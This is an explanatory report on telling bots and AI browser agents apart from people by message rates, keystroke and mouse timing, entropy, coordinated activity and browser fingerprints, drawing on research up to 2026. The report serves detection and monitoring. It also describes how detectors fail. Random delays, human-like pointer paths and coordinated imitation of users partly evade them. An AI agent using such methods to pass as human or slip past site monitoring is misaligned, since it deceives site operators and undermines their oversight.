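EU law classifies automated trading partly by message rate. Article 19 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) defines a "high message intraday rate", one of the features of high-frequency trading. A firm reaches this rate if it sends an average of at least two messages per second about a single financial instrument, such as one company's shares, or at least four per second across all instruments on a trading venue. The calculation covers only instruments with a liquid market, and mainly messages for trades on the firm's own account.

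A person could send two messages in one second, but averaging that rate over an eight-hour trading day would take 57,600 messages, so the threshold is a limit on endurance.

FIA (2015), a futures industry trade association, reported that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, had offered the Commission a choice between fixed and relative thresholds. The Commission chose fixed ones. A relative threshold, like a percentile, can move as other traders get faster.

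Trading fast enough to cross the threshold does not itself break the law, but the firm may then need authorisation. ESMA's *High-Frequency Trading (HFT) technique* (2017) instructs firms to check at least once a month whether their trading now requires it. Separate rules cover how firms control their software, and ESMA's guidance on algorithmic trading (2026) focuses on matters such as testing, governance and pre-trade controls.

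A company could treat its declared agents similarly. It could use an agent's action rate to decide how much testing and supervision the agent needs, without treating a high rate as evidence of misconduct.

### How honest people exceed human limits

Ordinary software lets people exceed any of these limits. If someone pastes a 300-word message into a form, a check that divides characters by time would calculate a typing speed of thousands of words per minute, although the user pressed only two keys. Autofill can enter a name, address and card number at once, and a macro can run dozens of commands from one key press.

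To make pages open faster, a browser may prefetch them, or download the pages its user seems likely to visit next. A website's log could then show ten page requests in a second while the user is still reading the first page. An employee who writes a short script to download 2,000 invoices leaves a similar record, and may have permission to open them all.

Mistaking assistive technology for an AI agent can do the most harm, because a block may shut out people who have no other way to use a service. Someone who can't use a keyboard may dictate instead. Ordinary speech runs at around 150 words per minute, faster than nearly all the typists Dhakal and colleagues studied, and dictation software may insert a whole phrase at once. Word-prediction software can do the same for someone who types with a single switch.

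Better records prevent some of these false alerts. A web page can distinguish a paste from a series of key presses, and some browsers label their prefetch requests. A monitoring system can then apply a typing limit only to typing, much as Korzekwa compared speeds in combat separately from idle key presses.

### What a rate violation proves

Suppose an account is presented as belonging to a person, and it issues 40 different commands in one second, with no sign of a paste or a prefetch. If the recorded times are correct, software must have issued the commands, because no person could enter them by hand that fast. But the times may be wrong. A laptop that loses its connection may store a minute's worth of commands and send them all when it reconnects. If the server records only their arrival times, commands that a person entered over a minute will appear to have been issued within a second.

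Even when the recorded times are correct, activity faster than a person could manage doesn't identify the software, since an AI agent and a ten-line script can leave the same record. It also doesn't show that the software was unauthorised, because the account's owner may have started it and the company may allow that. An investigator needs other evidence to find out who started the program, whose credentials it used and what the rules permitted. For a declared agent, exceeding a human limit shows only that software was acting, which was already known.

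## What did earlier bot detection learn from timing?

Years before language models could run an account, researchers were catching simpler bots that followed a script to post, reply or click "Like". Many of these bots never exceeded a human limit, but researchers could detect them because their timing was too regular or because hundreds of accounts did the same thing within the same hour. In one early test, a detector caught every sample of bot activity and flagged only 1% of the human samples. But bots that reacted to people were much harder to recognise by timing, and some detectors that did well in tests made many more mistakes elsewhere.

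### Entropy of the gaps between messages

A bot on a timer posts at similar intervals, whereas a person may send three messages in ten seconds and then nothing for five minutes. Entropy puts a number on this difference. The detector sorts the gaps between an account's messages into ranges, called bins, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of gaps that fall in bin i. If every gap falls in the same bin, H is zero. The more evenly the gaps spread over the bins, the higher it gets.

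Suppose two accounts each send nine messages in 320 seconds, and the bins are under 10 seconds, 10 to 30, 30 to 60, and over 60:

| Account | Gaps (seconds) | Share of gaps in each bin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40, 41, 39, 40, 42, 40, 38, 40 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 bits |
| Irregular | 15, 4, 125, 35, 7, 62, 22, 50 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 bits |

Both accounts average one message every 40 seconds, so a limit on the average rate could not tell them apart.

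This measure ignores the order of the gaps. An account that alternates between 5 and 50 seconds scores 1 bit, although anyone who has seen one gap can predict the next. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next gap is once the earlier ones are known:

H(Xₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁) = H(X₁, …, Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁)

In a long log of the alternating account, single gaps and pairs of gaps both have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is zero. In a limited log, most longer runs occur only once, which makes even random behaviour look predictable. The corrected version therefore adds a penalty equal to the share of runs that occur only once multiplied by the ordinary entropy. The detector calculates the corrected value for several run lengths and keeps the lowest.

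Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues (2008), in *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, applied both measures to message lengths and the gaps between messages in Yahoo's public chat rooms, where bots posted links to spam. They collected 1,440 hours of logs in August and November 2007 and spent about 100 hours reading and labelling them. They used half of the data to choose cutoffs that about 1% of human samples would fail, then tested the detector on the other half, 100 messages at a time.

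| Type of bot | When it posts | Samples caught by the entropy of gaps alone | Samples caught by all the tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | On a fixed timer | 172 of 172 | 172 of 172 |
| Random | On a random timer | 177 of 177 | 177 of 177 |
| Replay | On a fixed timer, partly repeating people's messages | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Responder | When someone uses certain phrases | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

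Together the tests wrongly flagged 17 of 1,713 human samples.

Random timers failed to hide the bots that used them. Some waited 40, 64 or 88 seconds between actions, and others waited any time between 45 and 125 seconds. The time between people's actions varies far more, with many short gaps and a few very long ones.

Responder bots were much harder to detect by timing. They might wait for a message that ended in a question mark and then answer it, so their timing depended on when people wrote. One such bot had settings for a simulated typing speed and a chance of ignoring a message. Even the corrected measure caught only 4 of the 30 samples by the gaps between messages. The lengths of the messages revealed these bots, because they assembled their replies from templates.

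Timing was better than message text at detecting a new kind of bot. A text filter trained on the August logs caught only 1 of the 40 samples from replay bots, which first appeared in November. The entropy test caught all 40. Its cutoffs came only from human data, so it needed no earlier examples of replay bots.

The test is slow, however. A bot that posts every 40 seconds takes more than an hour to send 100 messages. A 1% error rate was also easier to tolerate in Yahoo's chat rooms, where bots sometimes outnumbered people, than it would be in a company with few bots.

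Researchers soon applied entropy to Twitter. In *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) combined it with a spam filter and account details, such as the devices an account posted from. Nearly a decade later, *Analyzing time series activity of Twitter political spambots* (2021) calculated entropy alongside permutation entropy, which measures how much the order of longer and shorter gaps between posts varies.

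But on Twitter, researchers at Imperial College London found that automated accounts were harder to predict than accounts run by company staff, who posted mostly in working hours. The researchers thought this was because the automated accounts did many different things and often reacted to outside events. High entropy is therefore weak evidence of a person, even though low entropy is good evidence of a timer.

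### Posts at suspicious minutes and seconds

People rarely time their posts to the second, but a scheduled script may post at exactly 9:00:00, 10:00:00 and 11:00:00. In 2011 Zhang and Paxson used this difference to develop a test for automated Twitter accounts that needs only the times of their posts.

Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018), in *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets*, explain how such a test works. It assumes that a person's posts are spread evenly over the minutes of the hour and the seconds of the minute. It makes no such assumption about hours of the day, because people sleep and work. It divides the minute into bins and compares the number of posts in each bin, Oᵢ, with the number expected from an even spread, Eᵢ:

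χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Lundberg and colleagues divide the minute into 15 four-second bins, so with 120 posts, each bin should hold about eight. A person's posts would typically score around 14, and only about one person in 1,000 would score above 36. A bot whose posts all fell in the first four seconds of a minute would score 1,680.

A very low score is suspicious too. If a bot posts every 61 seconds, each post comes one second later in the minute than the last. After 120 posts, every bin holds exactly eight and the score is zero. People's posts are almost never that even. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) therefore treats both extremely uneven and extremely even timing as signs of automation.

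Zhang and Paxson found a high degree of automation in 16% of active accounts. They also concluded that 11% of the accounts that seemed to post only through a web browser were automated and faked the source of their posts. Both figures depend on the threshold used and on the assumption that people post at random seconds.

Later studies found the timing test less useful. *Broker Bots* (Mittal, 2014), a master's thesis, examined the most active accounts during events such as the Boston Marathon bombing and found that timing did not help to separate bots from people. Bot owners were also moving to services such as IFTTT, which can post automatically when a news feed has a new item rather than on a fixed schedule.

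Lundberg and colleagues added timing and other account history to a classifier that already used a tweet's text and basic details. This reduced errors from 27 to 26 on about 5,000 tweets. The timing measures worked, but the classifier could already identify most of the bots from their text, which was often repetitive. A weather bot, for example, uses the same few words all day.

When a classifier combines signals, one can offset another, as one of the remaining errors shows. A bot posted about tourist attractions exactly every eight hours, and both timing measures clearly showed this. But the text of its tweet looked human, so the classifier put the chance of automation at 48% and did not flag it. The classifier gave 58% to a weather bot that posted exactly every two hours. A simple tripwire for suspicious minutes and seconds would have caught both bots.

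### Accounts that act in step

An attacker who sells fake followers or "likes" needs thousands of accounts, and these accounts tend to act at around the same time. Cao, Yang and colleagues suggest mostly economic reasons for this in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014). Attackers control many accounts from a limited number of machines, which they may rent by the hour, and their customers set deadlines.

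Cao and colleagues built a system called SynchroTrap to find such groups on Facebook and Instagram. It treats each action as a user, a time and an object. The object is something the attacker's accounts have to share, such as the IP address they log in from or the page they are paid to promote. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The similarity of accounts A and B is the number of matched actions divided by the total, counting each match once:

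similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If account A uploads ten photos in a week, account B uploads eight, and six uploads from each match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and treats accounts connected by a chain of links as one group. Facebook's security team kept only groups of more than about 200 accounts, because almost every account in groups that large turned out to be malicious.

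The size requirement matters because single coincidences are common. More than 100,000 people may use the same IP address in a day, so many of them will log in within an hour of each other. Hundreds of unconnected people are much less likely to keep doing so all week.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked random samples of the accounts by hand and confirmed that 99% to 100% were malicious, depending on the type of activity. That precision is far higher than that of the travel checks at the Berkeley laboratory, but it doesn't show how many malicious accounts the system missed. The results would not have included one person's stolen account or a group of 50 fake ones.

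Facebook's existing checks for abrupt changes in activity had missed 76% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught promoting pages, 89% of those it caught following people on Instagram, and 98% of those it caught through their logins. These accounts had avoided sudden bursts of activity but still acted at similar times to one another.

Facebook sent large groups of detected accounts a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for software). In each type of activity, the system caught 5% to 15% of the accounts a second time. The attackers were using some of these accounts again after either an attacker or the real owner passed the challenge.

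Facebook now removes networks of accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", even if the individual posts would be allowed. Attackers can respond by spreading their actions out, which takes more time or more machines. Coordinated timing is a weak signal for declared agents, because a company may start 300 instances of the same agent at 9:00 every morning.

Locations can also expose a group. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (Echeverria, Besel and Zhou, 2017) describes more than 350,000 accounts that tweeted random quotations from Star Wars novels. Their stated locations were spread evenly over two rectangles covering Europe and the United States, including the sea and deserts. Real users aren't spread evenly over land and water, although a single tweet from the sea proves nothing, since people tweet from ships.

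### Contradictions in a device's description of itself

The check most similar to impossible travel compares details that a device reveals about itself. When a browser loads a page, the site can read its version, operating system, screen size, time zone and other attributes, which together form a browser fingerprint. Bot makers fake these attributes to make their bots look like ordinary customers, but a faked attribute can conflict with another.

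*FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan et al., 2024) looked for two types of conflict. A spatial inconsistency is a conflict between two attributes in the same fingerprint, such as a device listed as an iPhone with a screen size no iPhone has. A temporal inconsistency is a change between visits in an attribute that should stay the same, such as the number of processor cores in a device whose browser the site recognises by its cookie.

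Venugopalan and colleagues set up a website and bought traffic from 20 services that advertised realistic, undetectable visits. Because they had bought the traffic, they knew it was automated. Of about half a million requests, roughly 53% got past DataDome and 45% got past BotD, two commercial bot detectors. The researchers then searched the data for combinations of attributes that real devices should not produce and turned them into rules. The rules reduced the share of requests that escaped each detector by almost half, so about a quarter of the bot traffic would still get through.

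As with impossible travel, a contradiction shows that some assumption is false, but not which one. Tor Browser, which people use for privacy, deliberately reports a standard time zone instead of the real one. A VPN user's computer clock may also not match the connection's apparent location, so a rule that compares the two would flag many of the same innocent people that a travel check flags.

These rules probably also become less useful as bot makers learn about them, since they can correct a script to report a plausible screen size. A program that controls a real browser on a real laptop doesn't need to fake anything, so its fingerprint may contain no contradictions.

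### Why good test results can be misleading

A bot detector's error rate is only as reliable as the labels in its test data, and outsiders usually can't be sure who or what runs an account. Gianvecchio and colleagues labelled chat users as human if their replies seemed too intelligent for the best AI of the time. That rule was reasonable in 2007, but it wouldn't work now that language models can hold a conversation.

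Researchers studying chat and Twitter bots also removed difficult cases. Gianvecchio and colleagues put incoherent, silent and non-English-speaking users in a separate "ambiguous" category. Chu and colleagues classified Twitter accounts by hand and discarded those that were too hard to classify, keeping 2,000 humans, 2,000 bots and 2,000 "cyborgs", accounts that mix human and automated posts. A detector in real use has to classify the difficult cases too, so it will probably make more mistakes than the tests suggest.

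Error rates can also change when a detector is applied to a new group of users. *Vaporous Marketing* (2015), a study of e-cigarette advertising on Twitter, used a detector that classified accounts by their text. In an earlier test on 1,000 users, the detector caught over 90% of automated accounts with a false positive rate below 5%. On a sample from the study, it caught 94.6%, but the false positive rate was 12.9%. If one account in ten were automated, precision would have fallen from at least 67% to about 45%.

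The longest argument over such errors was about Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that scored how bot-like a Twitter account was. It used over 1,000 features, including the timing of posts. In its developers' tests, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen person about 95% of the time. Many social scientists used it to count bots in political debates, often by treating every account above some score as a bot.

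In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tracked the Botometer scores of 4,134 accounts for three months, using three sets of known bots and two sets of known people, in English and German. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and varied enough over time that the same account could count as human one week and as a bot another. Even strict cutoffs mistook some people for bots and some bots for people. They concluded that most social science studies using Botometer would unknowingly count many people as bots.

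Botometer's developers replied that people were misusing the scores. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide for researchers, advises against relying on a single cutoff and recommends checking some accounts by hand and comparing score distributions between groups. Botometer looked at an account's recent posts, so a changing score could reflect a real change in behaviour. It also offered a separate score for accounts in languages other than English, and an estimated probability of automation that accounted for the base rate.

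This is a good answer for someone studying a million accounts, because errors about individuals matter less if the comparison between groups is sound. It helps a security team much less, because the team needs a cutoff to decide whether to challenge or block a particular account.

The dispute was never fully resolved. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Botometer has since offered only scores based on data from before June of that year.

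### What a speed limit would have missed

*Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) studied accounts that sold retweets on a black market. A speed limit set at the study's threshold for high activity would have flagged only 16% of these bots, but 42% of ordinary people's accounts. The share of an account's activity that consisted of retweets separated the two groups clearly, as did the time between successive retweets of the same post.

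A posting limit can even create the regular timing that reveals a bot. Twitter allowed 1,000 tweets a day through its interface for software, with smaller limits for each half hour. Zhang and Paxson argued, according to Mittal, that bots had to pace themselves to stay under this limit, and that the pacing left a pattern. A bot that posts as often as the daily limit permits, at equal intervals, sends one tweet about every 86 seconds. A person could easily type a tweet in that time, so no single gap is impossible for a human, but hardly anyone would keep up exactly that rhythm through the night.

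## Can timing tell an AI agent from a person?

In controlled tests in 2026, researchers could tell AI agents from people almost perfectly by how they typed, clicked and moved the mouse. The clearest signs came from the software that carries out an agent's commands, which can type a whole word in the time a person takes to press two keys. The pauses while the language model decides what to do next were much less useful. Accuracy dropped on tasks a detector had not seen in training, and most of the agents were not trying to look human.

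These tests matter mainly for undeclared agents, since a site already knows that a declared agent is software.

### How agents type and click

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. Seven browsing agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students supplied 546 records. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at its own address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced each record. A script on the page logged every key press, click, scroll and mouse movement.

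Three of the agents, Meta's Manus and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern, typed key by key. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, normally fills in a field without pressing any keys, but it typed in the forum task, where the instructions prohibited pasting.

| Who typed | Average gap between keys | Average time each key was down | Implied words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 120.43 ms | 97.48 ms | 55 |
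| Manus | 1.39 ms | 52.92 ms | 220 |
| Skyvern | 9.52 ms | 11.33 ms | 575 |
| Browser Use | 5.31 ms | 10.19 ms | 775 |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.56 ms | 0.94 ms | 8,000 |

Adding the time a key is held down to the gap between its release and the next key press gives an approximate typing speed. The students' 55 words per minute is close to the average of 52 that Dhakal and colleagues found in their much larger sample.

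Manus types about four times as fast as the students, which is barely above the 200 words per minute that no volunteer in Dhakal and colleagues' study seems to have exceeded. Its gaps between releasing one key and pressing the next are nearly 90 times shorter than a student's, but it holds each key down for 53 ms, which limits its overall speed. Regularity separates agents from students more clearly than speed does. The standard deviation of the gaps was 79 ms for the students and less than 1 ms for each agent.

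The other three agents, ChatGPT Agent, Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser, pasted their text, so they had no typing speed to measure. Skyvern mixes the two methods when a text is longer than 20 characters, inserting all but the last 20 at once and then typing those. For a 300-word message, a typing check would record less than half a second of typing at the end.

The timing a page records can also differ from the timing set in the agent's code. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 ms between keys and holds each key for 1 ms, but the page recorded gaps of about 5 ms and holds of about 10 ms. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued the key presses and then processed them in bursts.

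Mouse movements differed even more visibly. A student's pointer moved across the screen in a continuous path, while an agent's jumped straight to where it clicked. Agents also scrolled in jumps.

Two agents produced contradictions that a fixed rule could catch without any timing. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, although the Mac shortcut is Cmd+V. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of six agents, found conflicting labels in 89% of Browser Use's requests. For example, a request for an image inside a page might carry a label meaning that it came from no page. One of the study's rules is too strict, because it flags any page load that lacks a marker of a user's click, and a script on an ordinary page can cause such a load.

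### Why agents are both too fast and too slow

An agent works in a loop. Its automation software sends a screenshot of the page, or the page's code, to the language model, which often runs on a distant server. The model returns a command, such as typing "Chicago" into the destination field. The software carries out the whole command, then sends the model the updated page to get the next one.

The model therefore makes one decision for the whole word, and Browser Use can then enter the seven letters of "Chicago" in about a tenth of a second. A student would need about a second and a half, but could think about the next field while typing.

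Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, often found gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse actions. It attributes them to the agent's "thinking".

Suppose an agent fills in a form with ten fields of five characters each. If it pauses for 2.5 seconds before each field and types at Browser Use's speed, it would finish in about 26 seconds. A person who takes one second to reach each field and types at the students' average speed would finish in about 21 seconds. A limit on the time for the whole form, or on actions per minute, would not flag the agent, because it is slower than the person. Timing each field separately would show five characters typed in less than a tenth of a second.

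The length of the pauses depends on the agent. In Kang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's agent sent requests in short bursts with long pauses between them, and 7 of its 30 sessions took around 700 seconds. Claude was fast and consistent, while Gemini was slow but steady. AutoGen, an open-source framework, left the longest gaps between actions, probably because it calls the model before each one.

A person could produce any of these pauses. Someone reading a product description, for example, may not touch the mouse for a minute. An agent's pauses can therefore be unusual but, unlike its typing, never impossible for a person.

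### How accurate the detectors were

Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that a detector finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. When a detector sorts visitors into several classes, researchers usually calculate F1 for each class and average the results.

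Wang and colleagues trained their detector to sort visits into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. They used four fifths of the records for training and the rest for testing. With 50 measures of typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour, the detector scored 0.9994. With the details a browser reports, such as its version and screen size, it scored 0.82. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude could look identical in these details when they ran on the same laptop.

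Performance was much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on two tasks and tested it on the third, behaviour alone gave these scores:

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour alone | F1, behaviour and browser description |
|---|---|---|
| Forum reply | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Each task called for different actions, and an agent's habits can change with the task, as Claude's typing did. Mistaking one agent for another, such as Manus for Skyvern, also lowers the F1 score, but that might not matter to a site that only wants to know whether a visitor is human. The scores don't show how many of the errors involved people, so an F1 of 0.63 doesn't mean that the detector often confused agents with people.

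The higher scores in the last column probably overstate how well the detector works. Most of the agents ran on a few test machines, while the students used their own computers, so the browser description partly identified the machine. An agent running on its owner's laptop could have the same screen, fonts and time zone as its owner.

Because F1 includes precision, it also depends on how common agents are. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 agents and wrongly flags 10 of 100 people. Its precision and recall are both 90%, so its F1 is 0.9. On a site with 100 agents and 10,000 people, the same error rates would produce 1,000 false alerts, and F1 would fall to 0.15. Wang and colleagues had about 13 agent visits for every human visit, so their scores are a poor guide to precision on a site where agents are rare.

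Kang and colleagues tested a detector that used only the timing of page requests. They recorded 30 sessions from each of the six agents, 30 from people and 30 from each of three crawlers, which are simple programs that download pages by following links. The detector scored 0.85 over complete sessions. It recognised crawlers almost perfectly, but its score for people was 0.54, the lowest of any class. People probably differ so much in how quickly they move through a site that their timing overlaps with that of several agents.

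Measures of behaviour on the page, including typing and mouse movement, separated all six agents and the people without error. The task may have made this easier. The measures included which pages a visitor had opened, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in every session, so the detector could have recognised some of them by that omission.

Accurate detection also took time. In Wang and colleagues' test, the detector's score stopped improving after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone, or about one minute when it also used the browser's description. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so the detector that used behaviour alone reached its best score at about the time the agent finished. In Kang and colleagues' study, all the signals together gave an F1 above 0.6 after three page requests, while request timing alone still gave around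 0.3 after the first few.

Wang and colleagues also compared their detector with the free plan of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. They switched on both of the plan's controls against AI bots and sent all seven agents to do the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished the tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

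The researchers' own detector identified all seven agents, but they had trained it on the same agents and the same website. Cloudflare's free controls rely heavily on bots identifying themselves, and its paid products may do better. The comparison is good evidence that a site can't count on agents to identify themselves, but it doesn't show how well a behavioural detector would work on a site it wasn't trained on.

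### Automation software or thinking time?

A detector could recognise an agent by its thinking pauses or by traces of its automation software. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, a study led from the Technical University of Munich, examined which of these mattered. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser through Playwright, a common browser automation tool. The ten tasks included logging in, filling in forms and reading Wikipedia.

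Four detectors were trained to distinguish people from ordinary bots. Each then had to label every agent session as either human or bot.

| Type of detector | Agent sessions passed as human |
|---|---|
| Neural network (MLP) | 39.1% |
| Transformer for tabular data (SAINT) | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

XGBoost caught every agent, but Choudhary and colleagues consider this partly luck. It relied on features such as missing scroll data, which the agents' records happened to share with those of many bots.

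The researchers then added "agent" as a third class and retrained. They tried three types of detector, each on ten random splits of the data, and the detectors caught every agent in all 30 runs. They conclude that two classes can't properly represent three kinds of visitor.

But the change in training data could explain the improvement just as well. The two-class detectors' training data contained no agents, while the three-class detectors' contained hundreds. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. The third class does, however, let a shop admit a customer's shopping agent while still blocking spam bots.

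The perfect result also has a margin of error. Each run tested about 154 agent sessions that the detector had not seen, so even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 2.4%.

Choudhary and colleagues had expected the thinking pauses to be important. They designed four measures to capture an agent's cycle of pausing, thinking and acting:

- how much the gaps between actions varied
- whether the gaps fell into a short group and a long group
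- how much of the activity came in bursts
- how long the visitor waited before the first action

They then started with 17 measures of behaviour and removed them one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. All four pause measures were gone by the tenth step, and the detector still caught every agent. Removing the first eight measures, including three of the pause measures, raised the overall F1 from 0.987 to 0.996.

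The detector caught every agent and mislabelled no person or bot as an agent when it used only two measures, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down. But its overall F1 fell to 0.904, because it confused people with ordinary bots more often.

Both measures reflect the automation software. A physical mouse reports its position many times on the way to its target. Playwright can click without sending so many reports, and it normally releases the mouse button within 2 ms. These traces remained even when the researchers gave the agent more human-like pointer paths, including recordings of real people's movements.

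The detector therefore recognises Playwright rather than artificial intelligence. A short Playwright script with no language model would probably leave similar traces, so the detector might label it an agent. The study could not test this because the researchers generated its 5,000 bot records from assumed ranges of speed, click length and other measures.

A more serious weakness is that the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who had no article to read or form to think about, so the records contain few ordinary pauses to compare with an agent's. The study shows that its detectors worked without pause data, but pauses might be more useful in a comparison with people doing the same tasks as the agents.

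People also tend to move the mouse almost constantly while solving a visual puzzle but much less while reading, so some of the difference in mouse activity may come from the task. Choudhary and colleagues removed measures closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, to address this, and their detectors still caught every agent. But they kept the rate of mouse events, which probably also depends on the task.

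All the agent sessions used the same model and automation tool. The researchers point out that an agent that sends its clicks and key presses by another route might not leave these traces.

### Telling one model from another

Thinking time is more useful once a site knows that a visitor is an agent and wants to identify the language model controlling it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through the same automation software on research tasks in Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A script on the page recorded their actions and timings.

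The best type of detector tested had an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing would have scored about 0.07. The easiest model to recognise, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, reached 0.96 on one set.

Timing was the strongest signal on the set of tasks analysed in detail. The most informative measures included how much the gaps between actions varied, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action. Two of these closely resemble measures that the Munich detector did not need.

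The two results are compatible. All 14 models used the same automation software, so its traces could not distinguish them, but each model took a characteristic time to decide. In the Munich study, the software's traces appeared in every agent session and no human session, so the detector could tell the two apart with little use of the pauses.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried adding random delays between actions, which sharply reduced the accuracy of a detector trained on normal sessions. After they retrained it on delayed sessions, the detector recovered most of its accuracy, partly by relying more on what the models did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links.

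Changing the automation software reduced detection accuracy more. A detector trained on sessions from one program did little better than guessing on sessions from another, though training on both brought the F1 score back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. A model's timing could also change when its provider moves it to faster servers. Lugoloobi and colleagues could still identify three of the models after varying the software that ran them, but they did not vary the type of processor or the servers' location.

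The detector needed a fairly long session to identify a model. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50, 0.72 after 100 and 0.75 for complete sessions.

Models that were not in a detector's training data are harder to handle. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and tested whether the detector would flag it as unfamiliar. For most models, it did so somewhat better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, but when it was left out, the detector did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. A model can therefore be easy to distinguish from the others in training and still be mistaken for one of them when it is new. Wang and colleagues' detector has no "unknown" class, so it would have to label an unfamiliar agent as a person or as one of the seven agents it was trained on.

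This study included no people. It assumes the site has already identified the visitor as an agent, so its scores don't measure how well timing separates agents from humans. The researchers see model identification mainly as a security risk, because a malicious site could then choose an attack known to work on that model.

### People who look like agents

A brief visit may leave too little evidence to tell whether the visitor is a person. Akamai built a detector for short records of mouse activity, using the same kind of neural network that language models use. The network treats each mouse event like a word in a sentence and learns how the events are related. An agent's cursor typically appears at one point, moves directly to another and clicks, while a person's cursor wanders and backtracks.

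The people this detector mistook for agents tended to visit a page, click one link and leave. Someone who knows exactly what they want can move as directly as an agent. Akamai expects that adding the average and spread of the gaps between events would help with these cases. But a visit with a single click contains few gaps, so timing may not help much with the shortest visits.

People who browse with a keyboard or screen reader could also be mistaken for agents, because they may produce almost no mouse events, which was one of the two signs the Munich detector relied on. The most important behavioural measure in Wang and colleagues' detector was whether a visitor pasted text, which people also do. The 56 undergraduates in their study, all from one university, probably included few users of assistive technology.

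A site can reduce this uncertainty by collecting more evidence before it decides. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentShield, a detection system that uses forms that change as the visitor fills them in. The forms record how much the mouse moves, how long each key stays down and how quickly the visitor reacts to a new field. The length of a key press depends on the automation software, while the reaction to a new field can include the time the model takes to decide. The extra steps give a site more data than a single click, but every human visitor has to spend time on them.

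These measures work best against agents that don't disguise their behaviour. In a stress test, Nilforushan and colleagues found that coordinated imitation of human users got past the detectors they tested, although the timing between actions remained a possible signal.

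## What do simultaneous sessions show when agents share accounts?

When an account has two sessions open at once, the usual explanations are a second device, a shared password or a theft. Now one session may also belong to an AI agent the owner started. An agent using its owner's login from a distant data centre can trigger several checks at once, even though nobody has broken in. A company can make simultaneous sessions useful evidence of a break-in again by giving each running copy of an agent its own credential and recording where it runs. Amazon already offers a similar check for servers. But this works only for agents the company manages, and other websites still depend on agents to identify themselves.

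### What two sessions mean for a person

Two simultaneous sessions aren't unusual for most people. In *Okta and concurrent session-limiting security requirements*, Iske gives the example of someone who is logged in to email at a workstation and then tries to read it on a phone. A strict limit of one session would lock the phone out.

A second simultaneous session is more suspicious when it comes from far away. *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, the documentation for a monitoring service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an alert for a user who logs in successfully from several parts of the world at around the same time. A thief could cause this, but so could two colleagues who share a password and work in different countries. AWS rates the alert "medium". OpenAI also warns users when they have more simultaneous logins than usual, but says the warning doesn't necessarily indicate wrongdoing.

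### Limits on concurrent sessions

Control AC-10 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, limits how many sessions an account can have open at once. Each organisation chooses the limit and which accounts it covers, so a company could limit only its administrators. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, sets the limits for its most sensitive systems at three sessions for privileged access and two for everyone else, according to Cloudaware's *AC-10 Concurrent Session Control (H)*.

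Whether a third session is impossible depends on how the system applies a two-session limit. If the system refuses to open a third session, a log that shows three at once means that either the limit failed or the log is wrong. If the system only reports the third session, the alert means that someone has exceeded the limit, which one person can do by signing in on a laptop, a phone and a tablet.

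The control also counts sessions by account rather than by person. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-10 Concurrent Session Control*, it doesn't address a single user with sessions under several accounts.

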